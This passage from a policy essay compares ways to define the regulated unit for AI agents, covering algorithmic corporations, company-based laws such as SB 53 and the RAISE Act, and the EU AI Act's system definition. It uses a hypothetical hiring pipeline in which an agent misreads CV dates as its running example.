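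One proposed unit is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which could own property, make contracts and be sued, like an ordinary company. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Without the certificate, an AI could not make a contract or spend money on the A-corp's behalf.

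Arbel and colleagues expect these companies (A-corps) to sort AIs into coherent groups without a regulator. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an AI manager would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose these AIs badly would lose their resources and disappear. Those that survived would avoid breaking the law because damages would leave them with less to spend on their goals.

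Suppose Parser's owners put its agent into an A-corp. The A-corp would sign a contract with Integrator and attach its certificate to every table. If the A-corp had to pay for wrong dates, its AI manager would have a reason to test two-column CVs. It wouldn't matter whether one copy of the agent or seventeen had read the CVs, because all of them would act for the same A-corp.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime, since each would have a known human owner. A-corps would have this effect only if AIs were required to use them, because criminals would rather stay anonymous. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could make using an A-corp a condition of access to things that are hard to do without, such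 as computing power or the US market.

I'm not convinced that A-corps would help much in the hiring pipeline. A certificate is useful when the other side can refuse to deal with an AI that doesn't have one, as a bank can with a loan application. The payroll clerk can't refuse a rejection email, and she doesn't get an interview whether or not it has a valid certificate.

Parser's agent also isn't hiding a plan from Parser. It misreads columns, and making Parser pay would give Parser's staff the same reason to fix the problem. Thick identity makes more sense for an agent that manages its own budget for months with little supervision. Even then, an A-corp with no money couldn't compensate anyone, so lawmakers would probably have to require insurance.

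### Regulating the company

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, in which the regulated unit is the company. If Modelmaker had to report dangerous incidents involving any of its models, nobody would need to work out where one model ends and the next begins. This rule would also cover the Claude models that fall below the compute threshold in California's SB 53.

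Gardhouse and colleagues see SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of this shift from regulating the artifact to regulating the developer. The laws make that shift only partly, because both still identify a frontier developer by the compute used to train its models. The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers' extra duties comes closer to regulating the company itself.

A revenue threshold like that would do little to help the payroll clerk. Modelmaker might be above it, but Integrator, Parser and Ranker could each have twenty employees and fall below it. The wrong dates, the penalty for the gap and the failure to check the table against the CV would then all come from companies the law doesn't cover. Gardhouse and colleagues object more generally that small companies can also develop or use very capable agents.

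Supporters could reply that these laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, not bad rankings, and that a few large companies develop most of the models that could cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to have such laws, but not to rely on them for hiring.

A company-based rule doesn't have to depend on size. A government could license every company that sells recruitment software, as it licenses banks. That would include Integrator and Ranker. But Parser would say that it sells document software, and the regulator would again have to ask what Parser's agent is for.

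### Four units compared

| Unit | Classifying risk | Registering | Attributing incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Works well for hiring, but misses harm that isn't a decision about a person | No register in Colorado's law | Starts with the person affected and can expose a wrong date, but may miss patterns |
| Action | Treats a rejection differently from an acknowledgement | Inventory stays with the provider unless the law requires publication | Shows which step changed something, if the logs are complete |
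| Agent | An identifier alone says nothing about risk | Works well, because entries can refer to one another | Shows which agent acted, but not whose mistake it was |
| Company | Easy to apply, but a size threshold misses Integrator | Produces a short list of companies, without their products' parts | Gives the authority someone to contact, but not the cause |

The four approaches can be combined. A law could classify the hiring pipeline by the decisions it influences, register its agents under permanent numbers and require logs of its external actions. Employer's letter to the payroll clerk could then list the numbers of Integrator's product and of Parser's and Ranker's agents. If applicants to thirty employers compared their letters, they might notice that every letter listed the number of Ranker's agent.

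Each additional unit means more work for companies and authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice wanted 200 people on the team implementing the AI Act. If nobody has time to read incident reports, the choice of unit for those reports makes little difference.

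### The case for keeping the AI system

Nannini and colleagues defend the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Because it describes what a system does, legislators don't have to rewrite the law for every new architecture. For example, an agent's growing memory can count as "adaptiveness".

The Commission can then adapt the rules to agents through guidelines, as with its draft rule on combined systems, without asking legislators to change the definition.

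Colorado's experience also supports keeping the present unit. Companies that prepared for its 2024 law had to start again two years later with different terms and duties. A similar change in the EU would affect every part of the Act, including the technical standards that are already late.

However, guidance has also been slow, and courts don't have to follow it. A company that disagrees with the rule on combined systems could challenge it, and the challenge might take years to resolve.

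Guidance can explain which agents to classify together, but it can't add a parts list to the register's entry form.
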